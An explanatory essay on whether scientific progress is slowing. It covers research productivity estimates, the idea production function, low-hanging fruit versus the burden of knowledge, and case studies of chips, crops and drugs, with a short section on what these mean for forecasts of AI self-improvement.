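# Is scientific progress slowing? The evidence on exhausted low-hanging fruit and the burden of training researchers

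## What it means for science to slow down

Economists track technological progress mainly through productivity, which is how much an economy produces from the labour and machinery it uses. Over the past century the United States has put far more people and money into research, but its productivity grows no faster than before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, an average of 4.3 per cent a year. Productivity growth slowed somewhat over the same decades, by a factor of less than two. If it had risen in proportion to research effort, a growth rate of 1 per cent in the 1930s would have become 23 per cent.

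Many people read such figures as evidence that science is slowing down. "Slowing down" can mean several things, and the figures are much stronger evidence for some than for others.

### What the figures measure

*Research effort* is the number of skilled people that research money could have hired, or the "effective number of researchers". Bloom and colleagues calculated it by dividing US investment in "intellectual property products" (mostly research and development, or R&D, but also software, books, music and films) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Dividing by a wage matters because a richer economy pays its scientists more, so spending would rise even if the same people did the same work. It also roughly corrects for talent, since a weaker recruit on lower pay adds less to the total.

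The output is *total factor productivity* (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP can't be observed directly, but in the 1950s the economist Robert Solow worked out how to infer it. He subtracted the part of output growth that extra labour and capital could account for, and credited the rest to technology and better organisation. Jason Crawford's essay *Draft for comment* recounts that Solow found output per worker had more than doubled from 1909 to 1949, while capital per worker had grown by only about 30 per cent. Solow credited seven-eighths of the gain to technical factors.

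Total factor productivity (TFP) is a remainder, so its size depends on what the economist subtracts. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that an economist who credits more growth to schooling, or who allows for resources stuck in the wrong uses, will attribute a different amount to ideas from the same GDP data. TFP also measures only the ideas that people put to use. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, contrast Leonardo da Vinci's 1485 design for a flapping-wing flying machine, which had essentially no effect on society, with the heavy plough, which made northern Europe's soils productive. Measured by productivity, the plough is a much larger advance, and a discovery about distant galaxies may not count at all.

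*Research productivity* is the growth rate of TFP, or of some narrower output such as chip density or crop yield, divided by research effort. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell 41-fold for the US economy as a whole. Most of the fall came from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the rest came from slower growth.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that science is slowing down may mean that the world makes fewer advances each year, that technology improves by a smaller percentage each year, or that each researcher achieves less. Science can slow down in one of these senses without slowing down in the others.

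Productivity can rise by the same amount each year while its percentage growth rate falls. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that American total factor productivity (TFP) has grown this way. If TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it gains about 0.025 every year. That step was 2.5 per cent of the total at the start, 1.25 per cent forty years later, when TFP had doubled, and around 1 per cent after sixty years. The three economists fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data for 1947 to 1983, then compared both with the data up to 2019. The exponential curve overshot badly, while the straight line stayed close. The straight line also predicted better in most of the 23 countries they examined. If they are right, yearly advances in the United States have not become smaller, even though the percentage growth rate has more than halved.

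The gap between total progress and progress per researcher is wider still. In an episode of the Institute for Progress's *The Metascience 101 Podcast Series*, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, argued that science is slowing per capita but not as a whole. He estimated that the number of practising scientists has grown perhaps 20-fold since the Second World War. He left open whether total output has risen or fallen, but found it very hard to believe that it had also risen 20-fold. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, took much the same position on technology. He was unsure whether the overall pace is rising or falling, but thought it "much less debatable" that extra R&D no longer brings a matching increase in progress. One of his examples was corn, where yields rise by about 2.5 bushels an acre each year while the research behind them has grown by orders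 of magnitude.

Cowen and Southwood also found in their survey that per-capita measures mostly show a slowdown, while measures of total progress usually look healthy. However, their per-capita measures include GDP per inhabitant, which is different from discoveries per scientist.

Critics dispute even the claim about researchers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity in the literature and notes that they do not rise and fall together. Some critics argue that ideas are becoming easier to produce, and others that the measurement is flawed.

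### Why economists count ideas in percentages

One of those measurement disputes concerns the unit for counting ideas. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed proportion, so a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. They chose this unit to test an assumption made in much of growth theory, including Paul Romer's influential 1990 model, that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage for ever. They acknowledge that the definition is a convenience and write that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

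Crawford uses a sales example to show how odd the convention can look from outside economics. A company doubles its sales two years in a row, first with five salespeople and then with ten, each closing $1 million a year. Dividing the growth rate by the number of staff gives a "sales productivity" that has halved, even though each person sells as much as before.

The objection is fair, but the decline appears even without percentages. If the yearly increase in American productivity has stayed about the same size in absolute terms since the 1930s, as Jones and colleagues find, and research effort has risen 23-fold, then the increase per effective researcher has shrunk about 23-fold. On these figures, each American researcher contributes less than before, unlike Crawford's salespeople, who each kept selling as much.

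### The idea production function

Charles Jones, a co-author of the Bloom paper, proposed a way to write the relationship down in 1995. Economists call it the *idea production function*:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. In words, progress depends on how much research people are doing now and on how much they have already achieved. (A full version includes a constant, which drops out with a suitable choice of units.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

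growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent β (beta) determines how fast proportional improvements get harder as technology advances. When β is 0, as Romer assumed, constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. When β is above 0, percentage growth slows under constant effort. When β is exactly 1, constant effort raises technology by the same amount each year, as in the straight line that Jones and colleagues drew through American TFP. When β is above 1, the yearly amount shrinks as well.

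The exponent λ (lambda) describes how scientific advance depends on the amount of research being done at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the advance. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the advance by only about 1.7, because some of the new researchers duplicate others' work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark, partly because their wage adjustment already allows for weaker recruits and partly because no one agrees on a better number. When they repeat the calculation with λ at 0.75, research productivity still falls in nearly every case, though less steeply.

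Dividing λ by β gives r, the *returns to research effort*. It is the percentage gain in technology from each 1 per cent rise in cumulative research effort, the total of all effort so far. Erdil and colleagues explain that, for an economy on a steady path, r is equivalently the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3, close to the 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues' working paper gives for the US economy. Then r is one third. If technology is to grow by 1 per cent a year, the term A^β grows by about 3 per cent a year, and research effort has to grow by 3 per cent a year to offset it. If effort stays constant instead, growth starts at 1 per cent a year and falls to half that after 33 years and a quarter of a per cent after a century. The table compares the two cases after seventy years.

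| After 70 years, compared with the start | Effort grows 3% a year | Effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 8 times as high | unchanged |
| Level of technology | 2 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| Size of the yearly advance | 2 times as large | about half |
| Percentage growth rate | still 1% | 0.3% |
| Yearly advance per researcher | one quarter | about half |
| Research productivity | one eighth | one third |

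Where research effort keeps growing, each researcher achieves much less than before, but the world still advances twice as far each year. Research productivity also falls further than in the case where hiring stopped, because technology has advanced further and the remaining problems are harder. A steep decline in research productivity can therefore result from doing a great deal of research, even if researchers are as skilled as before.

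Crawford argues that progress need not stagnate just because ideas get harder to find. Growth depends on whether more effort and better tools keep up with the rising difficulty of discovery. If difficulty were the only factor, he notes, progress should have been fastest in prehistory. An explanation for slower growth since the middle of the twentieth century must identify something that changed around then. Effort also cannot outgrow the population indefinitely, so effort and tools may not always keep up.

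The size of β remains in dispute. Jones and colleagues take their straight line to mean that the exponent 1−β is close to zero for the economy as a whole. That puts β near 1, far below 3.4. With λ at 1, a β near 1 would fit equal yearly steps only if true research effort had barely grown. They argue that formal R&D spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity, but that fraction would have to be very unrepresentative to account for such a large difference.

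### Two explanations for rising difficulty

*Low-hanging fruit*, which economists also call fishing out, is the explanation that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the next one takes more work, even for someone who already knows everything relevant to it.

According to the *burden of knowledge* explanation, each discovery adds to what newcomers must learn before they reach the research frontier, the limit of what is known in a field. New researchers therefore train for longer, or specialise more narrowly and rely on colleagues for the rest.

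Training also takes time from both newcomers and established researchers. Newcomers study for years before making a first original contribution, which shortens the career that follows. Established researchers supervise and correct them during hours they could have spent on their own work. Either demand on time can rise without the other. A student who learns a longer syllabus from textbooks takes little of anyone else's time, while a laboratory that doubles its intake of students may overload its senior staff even if nobody's training gets any longer. The two are also counted differently. A company's R&D budget pays for the hours in which a senior engineer trains a junior one, so those hours count as research effort although they produce no discovery that year. The years a student spends at university before taking a research job mostly do not appear in that budget.

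Both explanations imply a β above zero, so the 41-fold fall in research productivity does not show which is responsible or rule out other causes. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more of their R&D on defending their market position, and that a decline in basic research may have hurt the work that depends on it. Crawford adds that a good idea can be held up before it reaches the market, so research may be as fruitful as ever without TFP reflecting it. Telling these causes apart requires evidence about researchers, such as when they start, what they know and how they spend their time.

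### Why forecasts of AI need a value for β

Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to assume something about β, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find. They apply Jones's equation to AI, using A for software efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. With a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, growth in A fades if β is above zero, holds steady if β is zero, and accelerates if β is below zero.

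AI systems that do research change the calculation, because better software then supplies more research effort. In the simplest case, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^λ / A^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes it, "each round of progress buys less than the next round costs". Real AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage could hold progress back even if r is above 1.

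So a small disagreement about one exponent can separate a forecast of runaway progress from one of gradual slowing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it likely that AI research gets harder, as research does in other fields. It leaves open whether the slowdown in AI has already begun or whether automation will first raise research productivity dramatically.

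## Why discovery might get harder: the theories

The exponent β doesn't explain why proportional improvements should get harder to make. Several economists have built models that offer explanations. The models differ on whether researchers run out of good ideas, whether new ideas make further ideas possible, and how much the time researchers spend learning matters.

### Research as a search for a new best

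Samuel Kortum wrote *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) to explain why American research employment had grown six-fold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. His model is the standard formal version of the low-hanging fruit theory. In it, each idea is a new way of making some product, and its quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Producers use only the best technique, so an idea matters only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product.

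The first idea is always a new best. The second has an even chance of beating the first, and the third has one chance in three of beating both. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), shows that these odds are the same whatever the distribution. The expected number of new bests in N ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which for large N is close to 0.577 plus the natural logarithm of N.

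| Ideas tried | Expected number of new bests | Chance that the next idea is a new best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

Each tenfold rise in total effort adds about 2.3 new bests. So research effort has to grow exponentially to keep new bests arriving at a steady rate, which is the pattern Kortum wanted to explain.

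The same arithmetic applies to weather records. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, the statistician Ned Glick (1978) counted record highs and lows in 65 years of monthly rainfall figures for Vancouver, reading each series forwards and backwards. The formula predicts an average of 4.76 records per series, and he found 4.77. Athletes, by contrast, break records far more often than chance would allow, because recruitment and training have improved. Research resembles rainfall only if nothing improves the draws. Kortum acknowledged that successful research might create general knowledge that makes later ideas better, but left this out to keep the model simple.

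### How good each new best is

The pace of progress also depends on how much each new best idea improves on the last, which in turn depends on how rare very good ideas are. Kortum showed that the average percentage improvement stays constant only if quality follows a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance of exceeding quality x is proportional to x^(−β). If β is 3, ideas that are twice as good are one eighth as common, and each new best is on average 50 per cent better than the one before, however old the field is.

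I use β for the shape of the distribution because it turns out to be the same β as in the idea production function.

The best technique so far improves as the 1/β power of the number of ideas tried, and each year's research effort, E, adds to that number. Together these give dA/dt proportional to A^(1−β) × E, which is the idea production function with λ equal to 1. The returns to research effort, r, are therefore 1/β. If β is 3, doubling the level of technology takes eight times as many ideas in total. Kortum noted that econometric estimates of r were generally below 0.1, which would mean industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of productivity growth.

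If very good ideas are rarer than in a Pareto distribution, returns fall faster. With an exponential distribution, a common "thin-tailed" kind, each new best idea adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, and technology rises with the logarithm of total effort.

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

In his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher concluded from the history of science that discoveries rise with the logarithm of resources. As Owen Cotton-Barratt explains in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher had observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources behind them grew exponentially.

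Cotton-Barratt illustrates the law with medicine. If spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, every 3 per cent increase in total resources adds 0.6 months of healthy life, and a doubling adds about 14 months. Each further 14 months costs twice as much as the previous 14. A field that had already received a constant budget for fifty years would need another fifty at the same budget for the next such gain, and a hundred for the one after.

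According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher held that every answer raises at least one further question, so inquiry never ends even though knowledge grows more slowly than information. In *Quality Retardation*, Rescher (2009) added that the most important findings accumulate more slowly than routine ones.

The law is also another possible explanation for the straight line that Jones, López-Salido and Philippon drew through American productivity. Under logarithmic returns, exponentially growing research effort raises productivity by the same amount each year, so the line can be explained without assuming that true research effort barely grew.

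Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail in very young fields, where returns should be higher, and in nearly exhausted ones, where they should be lower. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler of how the number of first-rate contributors to a field relates to the total number. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in new ones the first-rate group grew with the square root of the total, so four times as many contributors meant twice as many first-rate ones. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that counting contributors is a rough way to measure progress.

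### The forager model

Scott Alexander uses one analogy for both low-hanging fruit and the burden of knowledge in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Foragers set up camp and pick the nearest food first, so the bare ground around the camp spreads. Each has twelve hours of daylight, and untouched ground yields 100 points an hour. The first forager starts at the edge of camp and collects 1,200 points. A later one walks for six hours, reaches ground that others have half stripped, and collects 300 points in the remaining six hours.

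The walk and the stripped ground contribute equally to the forager's loss. The walk, which represents training, halves the time she has to forage, and the stripped ground, which represents exhausted low-hanging fruit, halves what she gathers per hour.

The model predicts that later scientists will make fewer and smaller discoveries, and make them at an older age. It also predicts that amateurs will nearly disappear. In the model's foraging analogy, an amateur is like a weaver who forages for two hours a day near a camp where 99 per cent of the food is gone, and who collects 2 points. A full-time forager who walks three hours to ground where half the food is gone collects 450. The change should affect brilliant people less, because they learn faster or notice what others missed on familiar ground.

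Fields that earlier generations could not enter should escape the pattern. Alexander's example is machine learning, which Newton and Einstein could not study because they had no computers. Its discoverers should be young, but he found that most winners of its top prizes had long careers in the field's precursors, and he could not tell whether the prediction held. He also allowed that other causes, such as credentialism and older scientists' power over careers, may have contributed to the historical trends. He guessed that the trends are about 75 per cent mechanical and 25 per cent political.

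### Ideas as ingredients for other ideas

An idea remains available after someone has found it, unlike food that a forager has eaten, and other people can combine it with ideas they already have. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a growth model on this observation, comparing research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to breed new ones. His example was Edison's light bulb. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts that Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before he found a filament that worked. Each successful combination becomes a component for further ones.

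On this view, the supply of possible ideas grows faster than anyone can use it. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. Most combinations of ideas are useless, and the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most weren't like "chicken ice cream". Growth therefore still depends on research effort, because someone has to test the combinations.

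There is some evidence that combination matters in practice. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. This rise does not establish that combination keeps progress going, and Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, raises the possibility that combination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and slows progress.

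### Combination with a thin tail

Charles Jones, who proposed the idea production function, combined Weitzman's combinations with Kortum's search in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). He imagines a cookbook in which each recipe either includes or omits each ingredient, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and twenty make more than a million. Each recipe has a randomly drawn productivity, and the economy uses the most productive one.

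If the productivity of recipes follows a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the productivity of the best recipe grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes. But N ingredients can form 2^N recipes, and the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so doubling the number of ingredients doubles the productivity of the best recipe. If researchers increase the number of ingredients exponentially, productivity also grows exponentially, without the Pareto distribution that Kortum needed.

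Constant percentage growth still depends on a growing number of researchers. If each researcher adds the same number of ingredients every year, a fixed group of researchers raises productivity by the same amount each year, and β is 1. With a normal distribution, which has an even thinner tail, β is 2. Combining ingredients makes discovery much easier than plain search through the same distribution, but proportional improvements still get harder.

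The result depends on the shape of the tail. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, a lognormal distribution makes productivity growth accelerate without limit, while a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, makes productivity rise by only the same amount each year. No one can observe the tail directly, because it consists of ideas that nobody has had yet.

Critics may also doubt that researchers could evaluate so many recipes, since adding a twenty-first ingredient creates over a million new ones. Jones replies that people discard bad combinations quickly, much as chess grandmasters ignore most legal moves. In the simplest version of his model, the number of new best recipes per researcher stays constant, which seems manageable. He leaves out the likelihood that recipes sharing many ingredients are similar in quality.

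Patent counts can help decide between the two search models. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of valuable new ideas, each a proportional improvement. In Jones's model the improvements are small, so their number has to grow exponentially. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but 186,000 in 2019. Changes in patent law may explain some of the rise, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing the text of each patent with earlier and later ones. The yearly number of these rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, though it fell sharply during the Second World War and was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence favours a growing flow of ideas over a constant one, but it is too uneven to confirm steady exponential growth.

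### The burden-of-knowledge model

Researchers in both search models can start looking for ideas on their first day, which real researchers cannot do. So in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, built a model in which people must train to reach the research frontier before they can add to it. He designed it to match patterns in US patent records, including older first-time inventors, larger teams and narrower expertise.

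Everyone in the model begins by choosing a career. A production worker needs no education and earns a wage. An innovator picks an area, such as aircraft or drugs, and decides how much of its underlying knowledge to learn. Broader knowledge brings more ideas but requires more education, and the amount required rises with the *depth* of the area, meaning how much knowledge it rests on. Innovators also avoid crowded areas, where they are more likely to duplicate someone else's work.

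These choices even out incomes. If drug research pays better than aircraft research, newcomers choose drug research until crowding removes the advantage. In every area, the best plan is to spend the same fraction of lifetime income on education, so equal incomes lead to equal spending, even if one area is much deeper or more promising than another.

Researchers have to specialise more in areas with more to learn. Suppose the same education provides four units of knowledge in any area. If toys require eight units and drugs sixteen, a toy inventor can master half of the area and a drug researcher only a quarter. Jones assumes that carrying out an idea takes all the knowledge in its area, so the toy inventor needs one partner and the drug researcher needs three. Ted Hoff, for example, had the idea for the microprocessor and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but they needed Federico Faggin to turn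 the design into a working chip.

As incomes rise, each generation gets more education. If knowledge in an area deepens faster than the extra education can cover, people train more but still end up knowing a smaller share of it, so each has fewer ideas.

Rewriting Jones's growth equation in the notation of the idea production function shows how this affects β:

β = 1 − χ + s × n

Here χ (chi) is the effect of existing technology on the output of a researcher with a given breadth of knowledge. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if researchers are using up the good ideas. The term s is how strongly a researcher's output depends on breadth, and n is how fast breadth narrows as technology advances. If χ is 0 and there is no burden, β is 1. If χ is still 0 but s and n are both 1, β is 2, and technology grows half as fast for the same growth in the number of researchers.

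Fishing out and the burden of knowledge therefore affect growth in the same way, and a measured β gives only their combined effect. Jones accordingly suggests that the burden may be the real mechanism behind what looks like fishing out, or that it may slow growth in addition to fishing out.

The model probably understates the burden of training. It treats education as an expense that takes no time, whereas in a fuller version that Jones describes, longer training also shortens the research career. The model also has no teachers, so it leaves out the time that senior researchers spend training newcomers.

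Jones saw two ways that research could avoid requiring ever more effort. New technological opportunities could open fast enough to outweigh the burden, or the burden could fall. A scientific revolution might replace many special cases with a simpler theory that students can learn sooner, and better teaching might pass on the same knowledge in less time.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

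The table sets out what each explanation predicts about researchers and their fields if it operates alone.

| Observation | Low-hanging fruit alone | Burden of knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of a trained expert with the same breadth as earlier experts | Falls | Stays the same |
| Age at first discovery | No reason to rise | Rises |
| Team size and specialisation | No reason to rise | Rise |
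| Effect of faster learning | Small | Large |
| Progress in a newly opened field | Faster | Faster |

Comparing past and modern experts is the most direct test, but it is hard to find experts whose knowledge is equally broad. If the burden of knowledge theory is right, modern experts may achieve less each year because they know a smaller share of their field. A fall in their output is evidence that the low-hanging fruit has been exhausted only if the comparison accounts for this narrower knowledge.

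Ages and team sizes can rise for other reasons. Older scientists may control jobs and credit, as Alexander suggests, and expensive equipment may require large groups. Longer training combined with narrower expertise is stronger evidence that researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. Benjamin Jones argues that otherwise, people who studied for longer should know more of their field, not less.

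Faster learning would help a little even if the exhaustion of low-hanging fruit were the whole explanation, since researchers would start work sooner. In the forager model, removing the six-hour walk raises the later forager's haul from 300 points to 600. That is still only half of what the first forager collected, because there is less left to gather.

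## Output per researcher in chips, crops, medicines and national economies

Kortum's search model and the burden of knowledge both predict that researchers will make smaller proportional gains as their field advances. Testing this requires good records of both a field's progress and the research behind it. In a paper finalized in 2020, Bloom and colleagues assembled such records for computer chips, crops, new drugs, cancer, heart disease and publicly traded companies. Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that they set out to test a prediction of growth models, but the paper became famous for showing that technological improvement takes more and more R&D in one field after another.

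### Why the national figure was not enough

American research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, but unevenly. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it fell eight-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, with only a 1.7-fold fall after the 1980s. It rose slightly in the 1990s, when productivity growth recovered by more than research effort rose. Counting foreign researchers, whose discoveries Americans also use, makes the decline as large or larger. The number of researchers in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold after 1981, according to *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019).

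National figures can still mislead, because research productivity can fall across an economy even when no product has become harder to improve. Suppose an economy has 100 products, each with ten researchers who improve it by 2 per cent a year. It then grows to 1,000 products, each still with ten researchers and improving at the same rate. The economy now employs ten times as many researchers but still grows by 2 per cent a year, so national research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths. In the late 1990s several economists, including Pietro Peretto and Peter Howitt, built growth models around this possibility. Checking for it requires tracking a single product's improvement and the number of people working on it.

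Studies of single products have the opposite weakness. Perhaps every technology runs into diminishing returns, but inventors keep developing new ones, and a study of steam engines would miss the arrival of electric power. Bloom and colleagues answer with the national figures. Even if all growth came from inventing new product lines, a constant number of researchers should have been able to sustain constant growth, but in the United States far more researchers produced no faster growth.

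### Chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35 per cent a year. This rate held steady for nearly half a century, so the output side of the calculation is easy.

To measure research input, Bloom and colleagues collected the R&D spending of more than 35 companies. Many of these companies, such as IBM and Toshiba, also made other products, so the researchers counted only the share of each company's spending that matched the share of its patents concerning semiconductors. They then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers to estimate the number of researchers. Keeping up the doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since the pace of improvement did not change, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year.

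Bloom and colleagues also measured progress in chips by the total factor productivity of American semiconductor manufacturing, rather than by transistor counts. Research productivity still fell by 5.6 per cent a year when they compared this measure with R&D five years earlier.

### Crops

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat all roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues smoothed the yields because one drought can wipe out several years of progress. They then compared yield growth with research spending by companies and the government, once counting only research on the plants themselves and once also counting research on pests and weeds.

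The results depend heavily on the choice between the narrow and broad measures. Research productivity for corn fell by 9.9 per cent a year from 1969 to 2009 on the narrow measure, or about 50-fold in total, and by 6.2 per cent a year on the broad one, or about 12-fold. For cotton, it fell by 3.4 per cent a year on the narrow measure but rose by 1.3 per cent a year on the broad one.

The spending data are also rougher than those for chips. Nobody recorded how companies divided their crop-protection research among the four crops, so the economists averaged three indirect indicators, such as pesticide sales. They had the breakdown of seed research by crop for only eight years and interpolated the rest. Even sizable errors in these estimates would not erase the decline for corn, soybeans and wheat, but its exact size is uncertain.

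### Drugs and diseases

*Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, by Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 80-fold over sixty years. They called this trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

Scannell and colleagues offered four causes. Regulators tighten their standards after each safety failure and seldom relax them. Companies add staff and money, believing this will produce more drugs. The industry came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against single biological targets, which may work less well than older methods. The fourth cause is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on every effective existing drug, many of which are now cheap, much as a new song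 would struggle if every Beatles record were free and listeners never tired of them.

The Beatles problem closely resembles Kortum's model, in which an idea counts only if it beats all earlier ones. It can occur even if chemists have not run out of good molecules. A company could discover drugs as good as those of the 1960s, at the same cost, and still have nothing worth selling.

Bloom and colleagues made a similar calculation for 1970 to 2015, using wages in place of the general price level. Research effort rose nine-fold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a five-fold decline by 2014. *Breaking Eroom's Law*, a 2020 paper by Michael Ringel, Scannell and others, dates the turnaround to around 2010 and attributes much of it to better evidence, often genetic, about which biological targets matter in a disease. The US Food and Drug Administration now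 typically approves about 50 new drugs a year, roughly twice as many as in the mid-2000s. Eroom's law therefore no longer holds as a regular halving, although each new drug still requires far more research than in 1970.

Counting drug approvals gives a cure the same weight as a marginal improvement. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues instead estimated how many years of life people gained as death rates from each disease fell. They compared these gains with the number of publications on the disease or, in other versions, the number of clinical trials. Research productivity fell in every version, but the size of the fall ranged from 1.2-fold to 25-fold. Publications are a weak measure of research effort because scientists can write more papers without doing more research. Declines in smoking also lower death rates from both diseases, even without medical advances.

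### Listed firms, and two other countries

Chips and corn might be unusual cases, so Bloom and colleagues also examined companies in Compustat, a database of publicly listed firms. They compared each firm's R&D with the growth of its sales, market value, workforce and sales per worker. Research productivity fell by an average of around 10 per cent a year, and it fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms.

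The evidence from firms' sales is broader but weaker. A firm's sales can grow because it took customers from a rival, or stall because a rival did better research. Young firms also tend to grow fast and then slow down, which would look like falling research productivity even if their scientists were as inventive as ever.

In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020), Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund repeated the analysis with firm data from China and Germany and found declines in both countries, steeper in China. The finding makes a purely American cause, such as a change in US patent law, less likely. Their study shares the weaknesses of the original because they also judge research by the growth of individual firms.

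### How β differs between fields

These rates of decline give a value for β in the idea production function. If λ is 1, research productivity equals A^(−β), where A is the level of technology. It therefore falls at β times the rate at which technology grows, and

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth in technology.

For chips this is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. The table gives the published paper's main estimates. Its last column, 2^β, is the factor by which research effort must rise to keep up the same percentage growth once the technology has doubled.

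| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Effort needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Semiconductor TFP | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Listed firms, by sales | 3 decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 2 times |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 6 times |
| US farming, US research | 1970–2007 | −3.7% | 2.2 | 5 times |
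| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 | 9 times |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 110 times |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 80 times |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 150 times |

Chips are the paper's best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet they have the lowest positive β in the table. Research productivity for chips fell quickly because the technology advanced quickly. Each doubling of chip density made the next one only about 15 per cent harder, but there were more than twenty doublings. Corn yields less than doubled from 1969 to 2009, yet research productivity for corn fell about 12-fold on the broad measure and 50-fold on the narrow one.

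The units are not comparable, however. Doubling the transistors on a chip is worth much less to a computer user than doubling the harvest is to a farmer. The figures also assume that λ is 1, and a λ of 0.75 would lower all the positive ones. Each figure is best read as an estimate of how quickly one kind of improvement got harder over one period. For the economy as a whole, the published figure is 3.1, slightly below the 3.4 in the working paper.

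### What counts as one idea

In the most detailed attack on the paper, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that the results depend on how one defines an idea. An engineer might find a way to make every transistor 10 per cent smaller, which raises density by a fixed percentage. Another might find a thinner alloy for one part, which on their account adds a fixed amount. Bloom and colleagues count only in percentages, and find an 18-fold fall in research productivity. But the yearly increase in the number of transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Dividing that by the 18-fold rise in researchers gives a 64,000-fold increase in research productivity from the same data.

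The arithmetic in both calculations is correct, but a fixed number of transistors is a poor unit of progress. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Adding another 2,300 would have doubled that count, but it would not improve a modern chip with billions. Percentage growth is closer to what a chip buyer would notice.

The essay's more damaging criticism is that Bloom and colleagues chose their units inconsistently. They measured progress in percentages for chips, where it was exponential, and in years of life for medicine, where they thought it was linear. Choosing a unit to match the historical trend makes yearly output look flat, so measured research productivity falls by the same factor that research effort has risen, however fast the field progresses.

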